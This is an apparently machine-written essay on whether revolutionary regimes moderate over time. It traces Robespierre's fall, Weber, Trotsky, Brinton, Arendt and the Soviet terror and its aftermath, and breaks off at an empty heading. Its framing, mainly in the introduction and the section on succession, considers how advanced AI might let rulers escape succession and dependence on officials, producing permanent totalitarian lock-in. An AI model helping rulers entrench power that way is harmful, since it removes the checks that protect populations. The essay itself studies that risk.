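# Do revolutionary regimes moderate with time, and would AI stop them?

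## What it means for a revolutionary regime to cool

In 1937 and 1938, at the height of Stalin's terror, the Soviet state executed more than 700,000 people, according to Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017). Those imprisoned or killed included a large part of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the military high command and the state bureaucracy, according to Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov's *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-war Years*. Fifty years later the same party still ruled the country, but its leaders had trouble getting soldiers to act against crowds in the street.

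Several revolutionary regimes changed in roughly this way, and China after Mao is the other famous example. Historians call the turn a Thermidor, after the month of the French revolutionary calendar in which Robespierre fell in 1794. They disagree about whether it is a regular pattern and about what causes it. The proposed causes are the death of a tyrant, fear or greed among officials, the need to fix the economy, and disappointment. The dispute has recently come to matter in practice because some writers on artificial intelligence think future rulers might escape several of these causes at once.

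A revolutionary regime is a government that took power by overthrowing the old order and set out to remake society according to an ideology. Levitsky and Way (2022) use a stricter definition in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*. A mass movement from outside the state must seize power violently, the old army and police must collapse or nearly collapse, and the new rulers must then try to force through radical social or cultural change. From a list of 355 autocracies since 1900, they identify twenty cases, including Russia, China, Mexico, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. They exclude Nazi Germany because Hitler came to power through existing institutions with the backing of state officials, and Atatürk's Turkey because officials led the revolution from above.

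North Korea, Laos and Mongolia are also missing from the twenty because they were considered to be under foreign control. A 2023 review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* points out that Cuba, Vietnam and Angola, which are on the list, had powerful foreign patrons too. The omission probably matters little in a study of how long regimes last. It matters more in a study of whether they moderate, since North Korea is one of the plainest candidates for a revolutionary regime that never did. The looser definition is therefore safer for studying moderation.

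The rulers of such regimes are roughly of two kinds. Ideologues will sacrifice much of their own comfort, and many other people's lives, to put a doctrine into practice, while self-interested rulers mainly want power, safety, wealth or status and treat doctrine as a tool. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly distinguishes fanatics who would die for a cause from malevolent people who are mostly out for themselves.

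Real ideologues do come to power, and the best evidence is that early revolutionary policies are a bad way to stay in office. The Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the major cities when they took power, yet they abolished private property and repudiated Russia's foreign debts. Castro's government tried to export armed revolution across Latin America in the 1960s against the advice of its Soviet patrons. Levitsky and Way argue that nobody maximising his own power would run such risks with a weak state.

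Bloodshed is much weaker evidence of belief. Levitsky and Way also report broad agreement among scholars that leaders in Russia, China and Cambodia used purges mainly to concentrate power, as a self-interested ruler would. In practice a ruler can be both self-interested and an ideologue, and Stalin could be described as either. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always shown strongly narcissistic or psychopathic traits. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of ruler should react differently when a doctrine becomes damaging. A self-interested ruler drops it, but an ideologue won't drop it for that reason, so the regime has to wait for him to change his mind or leave.

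### Four things that can cool separately

Cooling is a regime's drift from ideological ambition and terror towards order, growth and its officials' own interests. The word covers at least four changes:

- the level of terror: how many people the state kills, jails or tortures for political reasons, and how safe an obedient person can feel;
- the ambition to remake society: how much the rulers still mean to change by force, from who owns the land to what people may worship and how neighbouring countries live;
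- the sincerity of the rulers' belief in the doctrine they profess;
- what officials are rewarded for: zeal in the latest campaign, say, or good harvests, quiet streets and loyalty to a patron.

China in 1989 shows that a regime can abandon most of its revolutionary program and still be ready to kill its opponents. By then the Communist Party had spent a decade letting markets back into the economy, and little remained of Mao's plan to transform society through permanent struggle. Yet when protesters filled Tiananmen Square, the army crushed the movement by force. Levitsky and Way argue that the party "elders", veterans of the Long March of the 1930s, played a large part in this because they saw the protests as an all-or-nothing fight and united the leadership behind the crackdown.

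Levitsky and Way distinguish high-intensity repression, such as shooting into a crowd, from low-intensity repression, meaning surveillance, harassment and quiet detentions. They think the capacity for open massacre fades as the revolutionary generation dies. Surveillance hardly fades, and in China it has improved. (The KGB, the Soviet security police, drew on roughly 11 million informers.) So a falling death toll may mean that rulers have become milder, or only that they can now stop opposition before it becomes street protest.

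Belief is the hardest of the four to observe. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers a rough guess that 5 to 25 per cent of the Chinese party's 100 million members are true believers and that most of the rest are careerists. It cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which 40 per cent of members believed in feng shui, which is not a Marxist idea. This evidence is weak, because a person can believe in feng shui and still make sacrifices for the party, and because ordinary members are not the people who rule.

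Official language doesn't show whether a regime has cooled, either. Robert Tucker, in *The Deradicalization of Marxist Movements* (1967), quotes the political scientist John Kautsky, who expected Soviet leaders to insist more firmly on world communism the further their policies moved away from it. If Kautsky was right, a regime can cool a great deal while still proclaiming its doctrine loudly, and the loud doctrine may even be a symptom of the cooling.

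The grounds for promotion are easier to check. Levitsky and Way write that as threats recede and founders die, ambition and patronage replace ideology and fear in holding the elite together, and the revolutionary party comes to resemble an ordinary political machine. An official in such a machine may believe in the ideology as much or as little as his predecessor did, but belief no longer helps him get promoted.

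### Democracy, collapse and survival

A regime can cool a long way without becoming democratic. In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, Linz and Stepan restate Juan Linz's argument that authoritarianism is a third kind of system, between democracy and totalitarian rule, and stable in its own right. An authoritarian regime allows limited pluralism, has a general mentality rather than an elaborate guiding ideology, and mostly leaves the population unmobilised. A totalitarian state that cools can become authoritarian and stay that way for generations. China is the obvious candidate. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes its present government as a pragmatic technocracy that is also authoritarian, hostile to democratic principles and systematic in enforcing conformity.

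Collapse is different from moderation. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, then fell to Vietnam in a war they had recklessly provoked. Their killing stopped because they lost power, which didn't require anyone in the regime to moderate. Levitsky and Way count four such early collapses among their twenty regimes, the others being Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919 and the first Taliban government in Afghanistan. A count of long-lived revolutionary regimes that moderated is skewed because it leaves out those whose radicalism destroyed them early, and we can't know how those regimes would have changed had they survived.

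Cooling is also different from lasting a long time. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, examined all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born of violent social revolution were especially durable. The book reports that 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, against 19 per cent of the others. But these figures only record who held power, so a party that spent its fourth decade collectivising farms would count the same as one that spent it selling them off.

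If anything, early moderation seems to have made revolutionary regimes less likely to survive. Levitsky and Way argue that extremism provokes wars, and that regimes that survive them emerge with a united elite, a loyal army and police, and no organised rivals. Revolutionaries in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau softened their programmes early to avoid such conflicts, and soldiers overthrew them after twelve and twenty-five years in power, respectively. These two borderline cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the regimes that lasted long enough to moderate late were often those that had been most dangerous early on.

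### Seven pressures to cool

Attempts to explain cooling keep returning to the same handful of causes. Each would work in its own way:

1. The ruler's death or removal frees his successors to drop policies that only he insisted on.
2. Officials' wish to be safe from purges leads them to restrain the police and the next leader, because terror at its height falls on them as well.
3. Officials' wish for comfort and property gives them something to lose from further upheaval.
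4. The need for economic growth pushes rulers to put competent managers, prices and trade ahead of doctrine.
5. Rivalry with other states punishes rulers whose dogma weakens their science, industry or army.
6. Loss of belief as promises fail leaves officials reciting a doctrine that no longer moves them to act.
7. Replacement of the founding generation brings in people who never fought for the revolution and have less stomach for violence.

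These pressures depend on one another. Soviet officers had good reason to want safety in 1938, after Stalin had purged 90 per cent of the top military leadership, yet Levitsky and Way note that he faced no challenge from the army. Fear of the purges could do little to restrain Stalin and became a political force only after he died.

When officials do get their chance, the result can be what Linz and Stepan call "post-totalitarianism by choice", in which the elite agrees, often for its own safety, to limit the leader's arbitrary power and reduce the role of terror. In change "by decay", by contrast, commitment to the ideology becomes hollow, mass campaigns turn into bureaucratic ritual, and small areas of independence appear because the regime cannot prevent them. Cooling by decay is harder to date, and perhaps harder for a ruler to stop, because nobody has to decide on it.

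The wish for property can lead officials to dismantle a regime, not just moderate it. The American Interest's *Why We Need Totalitarianism* (2015) portrays the late communist elite as seeking power for the sake of wealth, property rights and personal security, and as gaining these by privatising the state they ran. The old system was an obstacle to officials with those goals.

A revolutionary regime needs economic growth more as belief weakens. Levitsky and Way observe that a party held together by patronage seems more exposed to defections in a crisis, so it depends more on a growing economy to keep its members loyal. If so, the pressure for growth comes partly from the loss of belief, and counting the two as separate causes may exaggerate how independent they are.

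Of the pressures on a revolutionary regime, rivalry with other states has the least certain effect. Dogma can weaken a regime against its rivals. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But the same essay says that fanatical rulers can permit practical thinking in the fields that matter for power and leave the rest of society unchanged, and the Soviet Union did build nuclear weapons. Foreign hostility can also keep a regime radical. Levitsky and Way find that the siege mentality of revolutionary elites wore off more slowly where outside threats lasted for decades, as in Cuba, Iran, Vietnam and the Soviet Union.

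The effect of generational change is hard to separate from the effect of a single ruler's death. In the Soviet case, Levitsky and Way cite an unpublished study by Liudmilla Alexeyeva and Valery Chalidze, in which violent repression of protests dropped sharply in the mid-1960s, after the founding leaders had died off. The drop also came little more than a decade after Stalin's death, and in such data a slow response to his death would look much like a quick response to the loss of his generation.

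Two of the seven pressures work through succession, the passing of supreme power from one ruler to the next by death, removal or retirement. The extreme opposite of succession is lock-in, where a ruler, regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a briefing by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists foreign enemies, internal resistance and a "succession problem" as the forces that have so far kept any totalitarian regime from becoming permanent, and suggests that advanced AI might remove all three. Its example of the succession problem is Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power a few years before the Soviet Union collapsed. But he took office 32 years after Stalin died, and much of the Soviet cooling had already happened under leaders who did not intend to end the regime.

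Mortality and dependence on other people are separate limits on a ruler. An immortal ruler who governed through officials would still face their fear of him, their wish for comfort and their boredom with his doctrine. A mortal ruler who had machines do the officials' work might escape much of that, but his death would still leave a vacancy. The question is therefore which of the seven pressures depend on rulers being mortal and which depend on their needing other people.

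## 1794 to 1938: from the fall of Robespierre to a theory of revolutions

Maximilien Robespierre was 36 when he fell from power, so old age was not the cause. His power depended on other people. He sat on the Committee of Public Safety, the small emergency cabinet that governed France during the Terror of 1793 and 1794, and the elected assembly, the National Convention, had to renew the Committee's powers every month. On 27 July 1794, or 9 Thermidor, the Convention turned on him, and he was executed the next day.

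By then revolutionaries had been dying in the Terror for months. In March 1794 the Committee guillotined the Hébertists, a faction that wanted harsher repression and a campaign against Christianity. In April it guillotined Georges Danton and his friends, who wanted less repression. On 10 June (22 Prairial) Robespierre and his ally Georges Couthon pushed through a law that sped up trials and widened the definition of an "enemy of the people" to include anyone who interfered with food supplies or discredited the Convention. The accused lost the right to a defence lawyer, and juries could choose only between acquittal and death. The Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris condemned about 1,250 people in the roughly fourteen months before the law and nearly 1,400 in the seven weeks after it. Part of that rise came from a decision in May to close most provincial tribunals and bring their cases to Paris,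 so the figures overstate how much the law increased the killing across France.

The law frightened the deputies because it seemed to let the committees put them on trial without the Convention's consent. It also offended the Committee of General Security, which ran the police and which nobody had consulted. In late June, the army beat the Austrians at Fleurus. Fear of invasion had been the main excuse for emergency government, but Robespierre wanted to keep that government even after the victory. He quarrelled with his colleagues and stayed away from the debates of the Committee of Public Safety for weeks.

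On 26 July Robespierre returned to the Convention and gave a speech about conspirators among the deputies and inside the governing committees. He accused three men by name, hinted at others and refused to identify them. This was probably his fatal mistake. If he had named everyone, most deputies would have known they were safe, and they had not resisted when Danton was accused. Instead, anyone with something to hide had to assume they were a target. Joseph Fouché and Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, for example, had overseen mass shootings in Lyon, and Jean-Lambert Tallien had run the repression in Bordeaux. That evening the Jacobin Club, the political society where Robespierre had his most loyal audience, cheered the same speech and drove out Collot and Jacques Nicolas Billaud-Varenne, both members of the Committee of Public Safety.

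The next day Tallien interrupted Robespierre's ally Saint-Just at the start of a speech, Billaud accused Robespierre of plotting against the Convention, and deputies shouted Robespierre down when he tried to answer. The Convention voted to arrest him and four others. The city government, the Paris Commune, took his side, and jailers refused to hold him, so by midnight he was free in the city hall. The Convention then declared him an outlaw, which meant he could be executed without a trial. Its troops entered the building at about half past two in the morning, and he went to the guillotine that day with 21 of his supporters.

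The men who overthrew Robespierre were hardly moderates. The Harvard historian Crane Brinton (1938), in *The Anatomy of Revolution*, describes them as outwardly orthodox Jacobins, most of them deeply involved in war profiteering, speculation and parliamentary corruption, who feared the "Incorruptible" Robespierre. He thinks they had no plan to end the Terror and saw Robespierre's execution as one more in a long series, but public opinion then made it impossible to continue. If he is right, the plotters struck to protect themselves and their gains, but those motives don't explain why the killing slowed afterwards.

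### Getting out of the Terror

The Convention repealed the law of 22 Prairial within days. Over the following months it cut back the Committee's powers, released thousands of prisoners, closed the Jacobin Club, abolished price and wage controls and allowed public worship again. But it also condemned seventy members of the Paris Commune to death on 29 July. In the "White Terror" of 1795, gangs and local courts took revenge on Jacobins and on officials of the Terror, often by massacring them in prison. The dead numbered in the hundreds, compared with more than 40,000 in the Terror itself.

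The poor did badly as prices shot up after the controls ended. Brinton reports general agreement that the winters of 1795 and 1796 brought more suffering than any other time in the revolution. Hungry crowds invaded the Convention in May 1795, and the army forced their neighbourhood to surrender.

Bronisław Baczko, a historian of the revolution, argued in *Comment sortir de la Terreur* ("How to Get Out of the Terror", 1989) that the victors of 9 Thermidor still had to work out how to end the Terror. This was hard because the Convention had voted for the Terror's laws, so any honest inquiry would find its own members guilty too. Jean-Baptiste Carrier, whom the Convention put on trial that autumn for mass drownings at Nantes, told the deputies that everyone in the hall was guilty, down to the president's bell. They sent him to the guillotine and blamed as much as they could on the dead Robespierre,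 which let them abandon his methods without giving up the revolution or their own seats.

The victors also distrusted voters. Their new constitution of 1795 set up an executive of five men, the Directory, and the Convention reserved two-thirds of the seats in the new legislature for its own members. Royalists revolted in Paris that October, and a young general, Napoleon Bonaparte, put them down with cannon. The Directory annulled election results in 1797, when royalists did well, and again in 1798, when Jacobins did. Because it could accept neither outcome, it needed soldiers to stay in office. In November 1799 some of its own politicians turned to Bonaparte to help them replace it, but he took power for himself.

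So France became more moderate at home without becoming free or peaceful. Bonaparte made terms with the Pope, employed both royalists and men who had carried out the Terror, and conquered much of Europe. Most people who had bought land confiscated from the Church and exiled nobles kept it, even after the Bourbon kings returned in 1814. This lasting transfer of land became important to Leon Trotsky 120 years later.

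### Weber's account of what happens to disciples

Fear of a purge gives officials a reason to strike on a particular day. The German sociologist Max Weber described a slower process that needs no conspiracy and called it the routinisation of charisma. His account appeared in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920.

Weber used "charisma" to mean authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts. The leader picks disciples for their devotion, and they have no career ladder, fixed salary or rulebook. They live on donations or plunder. Such a group is unstable because the leader must keep producing successes, and because disciples grow older and acquire families. The disciples want the movement to continue, partly because they believe in it and partly because they live off it, and they want a secure place in it. So positions turn into offices with defined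 duties and incomes, and entry comes to depend on training or examinations instead of a calling.

The leader's death speeds this up because someone must choose a successor. Weber listed the usual methods: a search for signs, an oracle, nomination by the old leader, selection by the staff, or inheritance. Each introduces a rule where there had been only personal devotion. After enough such steps, people obey the office rather than the person who holds it.

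Weber had already applied the idea to revolutionaries in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He expected that a crusading leader's followers, once in power, would easily decline into ordinary seekers of jobs and spoils, and that their faith would become conventional phrases. He thus joined three of the seven pressures, the ruler's death, the wish for comfort and the loss of belief, into one sequence. But his account describes how people come to hold power and what they live on, not how violent they will be. This gap matters for the Soviet case, because a salaried official following a fixed procedure can still carry out a massacre.

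### The Bolsheviks look for their own Thermidor

Russian revolutionaries had studied the French Revolution closely, and Lenin had proudly accepted the label "Jacobin." His opponents raised awkward questions when they extended the comparison to 1794.

By early 1921 the Bolsheviks had won the civil war but were close to losing control of the country. Under "war communism" they had requisitioned grain from the peasants and banned most private trade. Workers struck in Petrograd, police units fired on demonstrators, and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once a Bolshevik stronghold, mutinied. Lenin crushed the mutiny but made economic concessions. His New Economic Policy replaced requisitioning with a tax, let peasants sell what they had left over, and legalised small private business. The state kept the banks, foreign trade and large industry. Lenin said the policy meant "reverting to capitalism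 to a considerable extent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why Lenin had to reintroduce capitalism*.

That August, Lenin complained that the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' socialist rivals, kept saying his party had gone back to capitalism and would meet its end there. Nikolai Ustryalov, a law professor who had worked for the defeated White government in Siberia, reached the same conclusion and was delighted. From exile in Manchuria, he urged Russian patriots to work with the Soviet state, arguing that the Bolsheviks would have to give up communism gradually while keeping Russia strong. He called this "going downhill with the brakes on", a phrase Trotsky quotes in *Thermidor* (1927, on Wikirouge).

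Lenin took the possibility seriously in private. *Trotsky and Thermidor* (Law, 2021) cites Lenin's notes for a party conference in May 1921, where he asked himself whether a Thermidor might come and answered that they would see. He left this out of the speech. A bolder remark attributed to him has the Bolsheviks making their own Thermidor to avoid the guillotine. Either way, Lenin managed the retreat himself because the economy and a mutiny had left him little choice, and it did not require the death of anyone in the leadership.

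After Lenin died in January 1924, the word "Thermidor" became a weapon in the struggle to succeed him. Law notes that Trotsky had dismissed the French analogy in 1923 as "superficial and inconsistent", but he had changed his mind by 1927, when he was an oppositionist facing expulsion. He told Aaron Solts, a member of the party's disciplinary commission, at a hearing before it that the French Revolution had two chapters. In one, the Jacobins guillotined royalists and the more moderate Girondins. In the other, the Thermidorians exiled and shot the left-wing Jacobins. He asked Solts under which chapter he was preparing to shoot the opposition.

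At this stage Trotsky still used "Thermidor" to mean the return of capitalism. He expected it to come from richer peasants and private traders, with unwitting help from the party's right wing under Nikolai Bukharin, who wanted to continue the New Economic Policy. He saw Stalin as a wavering centrist without a social base of his own. Law argues that this was a damaging misjudgement because it led Trotsky to give critical support to Stalin's moves against Bukharin, even though those moves also strengthened the methods that were crushing Trotsky's own side.

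### Trotsky's revised claim

Stalin then destroyed the private traders and the richer peasants, and capitalism did not return, so the theory needed revision. Twiss (2009), in *Trotsky and the Problem of Soviet Bureaucracy*, finds three main understandings of Soviet bureaucracy in Trotsky's writings up to 1936.

Trotsky (1935) admitted that the analogy with France had confused matters, and revised it. The French Thermidor had moved power from radical Jacobins to richer and more conservative ones, but it had kept the revolution's new property system rather than restoring feudal property. He concluded that Russia had followed the same pattern. Officials had taken power from the workers, while the state kept the factories and land. He dated the start of this Soviet Thermidor to 1924.

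In *The Revolution Betrayed*, finished in 1936, Trotsky explained how officials had taken over the Russian Revolution. The most committed workers had died in the civil war or risen into office and lost touch with their old workmates. The workers who remained were hungry and tired. Commanders from a demobilised Red Army of five million took over local government and ran it as they had run the front. Defeats of communist movements in Germany in 1923 and China in 1927 ended hopes of rescue from abroad, and officials offered a "gospel of repose" instead. After Lenin died, they opened the party to large numbers of recruits who were used to obeying. In Trotsky's account, Stalin benefited from the change more than he caused it, because the officials wanted a reliable arbiter and he suited them.

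Trotsky traced all this to scarcity. He compared it to a shop with too few goods, where customers must queue and a long queue needs a policeman, who decides who gets what and is unlikely to go short himself. His friend Christian Rakovsky, a former head of the Ukrainian Soviet government, had described the result in 1928. He argued that a communist with a car, a good flat and regular holidays lives in a different social world from one who mines coal, and that what began as a division of labour becomes a difference of rank. This is an early theory of the nomenklatura, the privileged class of party appointees, and is close to what Weber predicted for disciples in office.

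Trotsky gave little weight to the ruler's death. He accepted that Lenin's illness and death had hastened the outcome. But he quoted Lenin's widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, who said in 1926 that if her husband were alive he would probably already be in prison. She may have been right, but a remark by a bitter member of the losing side is weak evidence.

Law's main objection to the revised theory concerns property. In a market economy, owners keep their businesses when the government changes, so a political Thermidor can leave the social order intact. Where the state owns everything, workers who lose political power also lose control of the economy, and it makes little sense to say that their social revolution survived. Law thinks Trotsky explained well how revolutionary parties turn into bureaucracies, but explained poorly what kind of society Stalin was building. That seems fair, and Trotsky's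 account of bureaucracy is the part that bears on whether revolutionary regimes moderate.

### Brinton's fever chart

Brinton turned the comparison into a general model. He compared the English revolution of the 1640s, the American, the French and the Russian, and treated revolution as a kind of fever, for convenience and not as an insult. Early signs appear under the old regime, when government finances fail, prosperous people feel held back, intellectuals desert, and the ruling class loses faith in itself. Moderates take over first and can't cope. Extremists push them out and begin a "reign of terror and virtue", in which they try to make everyone live up to an ideal. Thermidor follows as the convalescence, perhaps with a relapse or two.

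He attributes the turn to fatigue. He thought that most people can bear only so much interference with their routines, and that even the zealous cannot live for long as intensely as their ideals require. Fatigue resembles loss of belief, though a tired person may still believe.

He uses "Thermidor" to mean much more than an end to executions. Exiles return, and a mixed new ruling class settles in to enjoy its privileges. The old church recovers, dance halls reopen, and the zeal to convert other nations becomes ordinary nationalism. The new rulers persecute unrepentant radicals and blame past horrors on scapegoats, preferring people who are already dead. Sooner or later a strong man takes control of the machinery the terror left behind.

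| Revolution | Height of the crisis | Start of Thermidor | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The year or so after the execution of Charles I in 1649 | Cromwell's dissolution of the Rump Parliament, April 1653 | Cromwell's rule, then the Stuart restoration of 1660 |
| French | The Terror under Robespierre | 27 July 1794 | A Jacobin revival in 1799, then Bonaparte |
| Russian | War communism, 1917 to 1921 | The New Economic Policy, 1921 | A "relapse" under the first Five Year Plan, easing from 1933 |
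| American | Never reached | Partial signs in the 1780s | No full cycle |

Brinton acknowledged that the American Revolution was an exception. Its moderates never lost power and it had no real reign of terror, so he used it as a sort of control. He still found speculation, a scramble for wealth, complaints about loose morals and a feeble revolt by the discontented, Shays's Rebellion. This should have worried him, because if a country can show these signs of recovery without first going through a terror, they may simply be what follows any long war.

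Brinton denied that his four cases were typical, restricted his conclusions to them and said that his regularities could not be used for prediction. Only England and France had completed the course, since America was an exception and Russia was unfinished. He had also selected successful Western revolutions made in the name of freedom for the many. This excluded fascist revolutions, so the pattern was not tested against Hitler, who was growing more extreme in office as Brinton wrote.

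Brinton's use of France as a template is a bigger problem than his small number of cases. He said Thermidor began in France when the assembly overthrew Robespierre, in England when Cromwell expelled the assembly, and in Russia when Lenin changed his economic policy while remaining in power. Using one label for all three obscures who forced the change on whom. Brinton also allowed for relapses into radicalism, which makes his model very hard to refute. He counted as relapses both the reopened clubs and revived slogans of France in 1799 and a period in Russia that lasted for years and, he believed, caused more death and misery than war communism.

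### Stalin after the supposed Thermidor

Stalin's plans for the villages were far more ambitious than anything Lenin had managed to impose on them. In the autumn of 1929, eight years after the New Economic Policy began, fewer than one peasant household in twelve belonged to a collective farm. By March 1930 more than half did, at least on paper. Stalin had announced that the state would "liquidate the kulaks as a class", meaning the richer peasants, though in practice officials could call anyone who resisted a kulak. The police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931. The state kept taking grain from the wrecked countryside, and most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed fall between five and nine million.

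The Great Terror came later still, in 1937 and 1938, and included more than 700,000 executions. Salaried staff of the kind Weber described carried out much of it, using forms and targets. In July 1937 a secret police order gave each region a quota and set an initial national total of almost 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Regional officials asked for higher quotas and got them.

Brinton was finishing his book while this was happening. He knew about the Moscow show trials and read them as the expected aftermath of revolution in a country without a liberal tradition. The mass shootings were secret, so he can't be blamed for missing their scale. But he had also claimed that pressure on the ordinary man was easing, and most of the dead were ordinary people. He treated how the old church fared as one of the best indicators of a Thermidor, and judged that Orthodoxy was gradually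 becoming secure again in Russia. In those two years the police shot tens of thousands of priests and believers, and by 1939 only a few hundred Orthodox churches were still open in the whole country.

He was right about much else. Stalin's government had made divorce harder, restricted abortion, praised family life and brought back the tsars as national heroes. Fashion shows and jazz had returned to Moscow, and officials were wearing dinner jackets. Trotsky's evidence about cars and flats was also sound. Both men noticed real changes in manners, privilege and official taste, but mistook them for signs of general moderation while terror and the drive to remake society by force were increasing.

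Several of the seven moderating pressures had the opposite effect in these years. Lenin's death brought Stalin to power, and Stalin reversed Lenin's retreat. Rivalry with other states can push a regime to abandon dogma, but it gave Stalin his best argument for haste. He said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and must catch up in ten or be crushed. Popular fatigue, which Brinton relied on to explain moderation, could also help a radical ruler, because exhausted people are less able to resist him. A new generation replaced the founders largely because Stalin had the founders shot.

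Stalin's officials lived comfortably but were not safe. Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934. In 1937 Rakovsky's communist with the car and the good flat was probably in more danger than the one who mined coal. The deputies of 1794 had faced a similar danger, but they could meet in a hall, vote and call on troops who would obey them. Stalin's officials had no such chance to act together, because the police watched each of them and reported to Stalin.

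## 1951 to 1991: the prediction that total rule would last, and the Soviet Union after Stalin

When Hannah Arendt published *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in 1951, Stalin was 72 and his officials still had no safe way to act together against him. Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, thought that Stalin and Hitler had created a new form of government, different in kind from ordinary tyranny. In her account, the worst terror in a totalitarian state begins once the regime's opponents are dead, when an ordinary tyrant could stop killing.

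She gave her reasons most fully in *Ideology and Terror*, a chapter she added to later editions. The Nazis believed in a law of nature by which unfit races perish, and the Bolsheviks in a law of history by which obsolete classes do. In her reading, both laws describe a movement without an end. If the rulers ran out of unfit races or dying classes, the movement would stop, so they have to keep finding new ones. Terror speeds up the process, and its victims need not have done anything. She thought the killing would go on even if such a movement conquered the whole world.

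Arendt saw births and deaths as a brake on total rule, because every new person may start something that nobody planned. She put less hope in Stalin's death, writing that the crisis that had produced totalitarianism would no more end with him than it had ended with Nazi Germany. As Brooker explains in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, she also thought that a totalitarian regime depends so heavily on its leader's supposed infallibility that any attempt to restrain or replace him would be disastrous for it.

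The Harvard political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski published a more cautious theory in 1956. They defined totalitarian dictatorship by six features: an official ideology, a single party that usually has one leader, police terror, and central control of the media, the weapons and the economy. According to Brooker, they accepted that terror might decline, as it already had since Stalin's death, but they expected this to happen because people would conform out of habit and indoctrinated children would grow into loyal adults. They also expected one man to take over again from the committee then running the Soviet Union. Brzezinski was bleaker in his own book that year, writing that the need for purges "will not diminish with the growing stability of the totalitarian regime", as The Harvard Crimson's *Purge Permanent Aspect of Russia, Brzezinski States* reported.

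Barrington Moore, a sociologist at the same university, had made a different forecast in 1954. *How Russia Is Ruled* (A.S., 1955), a review in an American socialist journal, describes the three forces he saw in Soviet life, which were the rulers' power, the needs of a modern economy and tradition. If power prevailed, the dictatorship would continue much as before. If the economy prevailed, managers and engineers would gain influence at the expense of the party and the police, and would bring in some legal order without democracy. If tradition prevailed, officials would become an upper class that looked hereditary, the central government would lose control and the country would stagnate. He thought a mixture most likely, with the managers dominant.

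Moore and Arendt disagreed about the purpose of terror. Arendt thought terror carries out the doctrine, so it should last as long as the doctrine does. Moore thought rulers use terror to change society faster than people want, and to shake up officials who would otherwise sink into routine. He compared this second use to the effect of competition on a business. On his view, terror should shrink once the rulers stop forcing rapid change, and officials should then become more entrenched.

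### Beria opens the camps

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Lavrenty Beria, who had first taken over the secret police in 1938, became head of a merged ministry of police and state security. Within weeks he had dropped the "doctors' plot" case, in which the police accused mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders. The case had looked like the start of another purge. He also banned torture in interrogations. On 27 March the government announced an amnesty. Over the next three months about 1.5 million people, some 60 per cent of all inmates, left the camps, according to Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag*.

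Beria had no record of mercy, and Tikhonov finds a better explanation for the amnesty in the ministry's files. In 1951 S. S. Mamulov, a deputy minister close to Beria, had proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners out of the camps and into exile in remote regions, where they would work for low wages. This would save the state 8 billion roubles a year. The amnesty freed almost exactly the mix of offenders on Mamulov's list. Thieves of personal property, for example, made up 24 per cent of both groups. Officials had complained for years that the camps cost more than they produced and turned petty thieves into professional criminals.

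Tikhonov's conclusion that Stalin's death merely gave the ministry an excuse seems too strong. The head of the camps had opposed the 1951 plan because he thought it would disrupt production, and the plan would have kept the prisoners under police control as forced settlers. Sending them home was a new decision, made only after Stalin died.

Most political prisoners stayed in the camps. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*, the amnesty covered people with sentences of up to five years, along with groups such as mothers of small children, teenagers, the old and the incurably ill. But political prisoners were often serving ten or twenty-five years. Thousands of them went on strike or rebelled, at Norilsk and Vorkuta in 1953 and at Kengir in 1954, where the army used tanks against them. The online exhibit *Dissidents* says these uprisings helped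 persuade the leaders to shrink the camps further.

Beria's colleagues feared him because he had the means to arrest any of them. In June 1953 army officers seized him at a meeting of the party's ruling committee, the Politburo, which was then called the Presidium. A general shot him in December after a secret trial. Tikhonov calls him the last major political figure in Soviet history to die in this way, though the new leaders also had several of his police associates shot over the next three years. Like the plotters of 1794, the new leaders had acted to protect themselves. After arresting Beria, they abolished the board through which the police had sentenced people without a trial, and put a new security service, the KGB, under the party's supervision.

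Another proposed reason why successors tend to be milder is plausible in general but fits the Soviet case badly. A reader commenting at Econlib, in a 2021 discussion of George Orwell, suggested that a dictator who wins by being the most ruthless man in the country also kills anyone almost as ruthless, so only gentler men remain when he dies. But most of the men in charge in 1953 had carried out Stalin's orders in 1952. Beria, who led the first reforms, was about as ruthless as anyone alive, and Nikita Khrushchev, who outmanoeuvred him, had overseen mass arrests in Moscow and Ukraine.

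The number of prisoners fell from 2.5 million at Stalin's death to 600,000 by 1960, according to research by the archivist Miriam Shprau, reported by eesti.ca. Executions had fallen much earlier. *Gulag* (2016), a guide from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, counts 786,098 people shot for political crimes between 1931 and 1953, the great majority of them in 1937 and 1938. The largest fall in political killing therefore came while Stalin was alive and firmly in control, because he ordered the mass operations to stop. His death can explain why the camps emptied and why officials stopped living in fear, but not that earlier fall. Still, only his death ensured that he would not resume the mass operations.

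### Losing power without losing one's life

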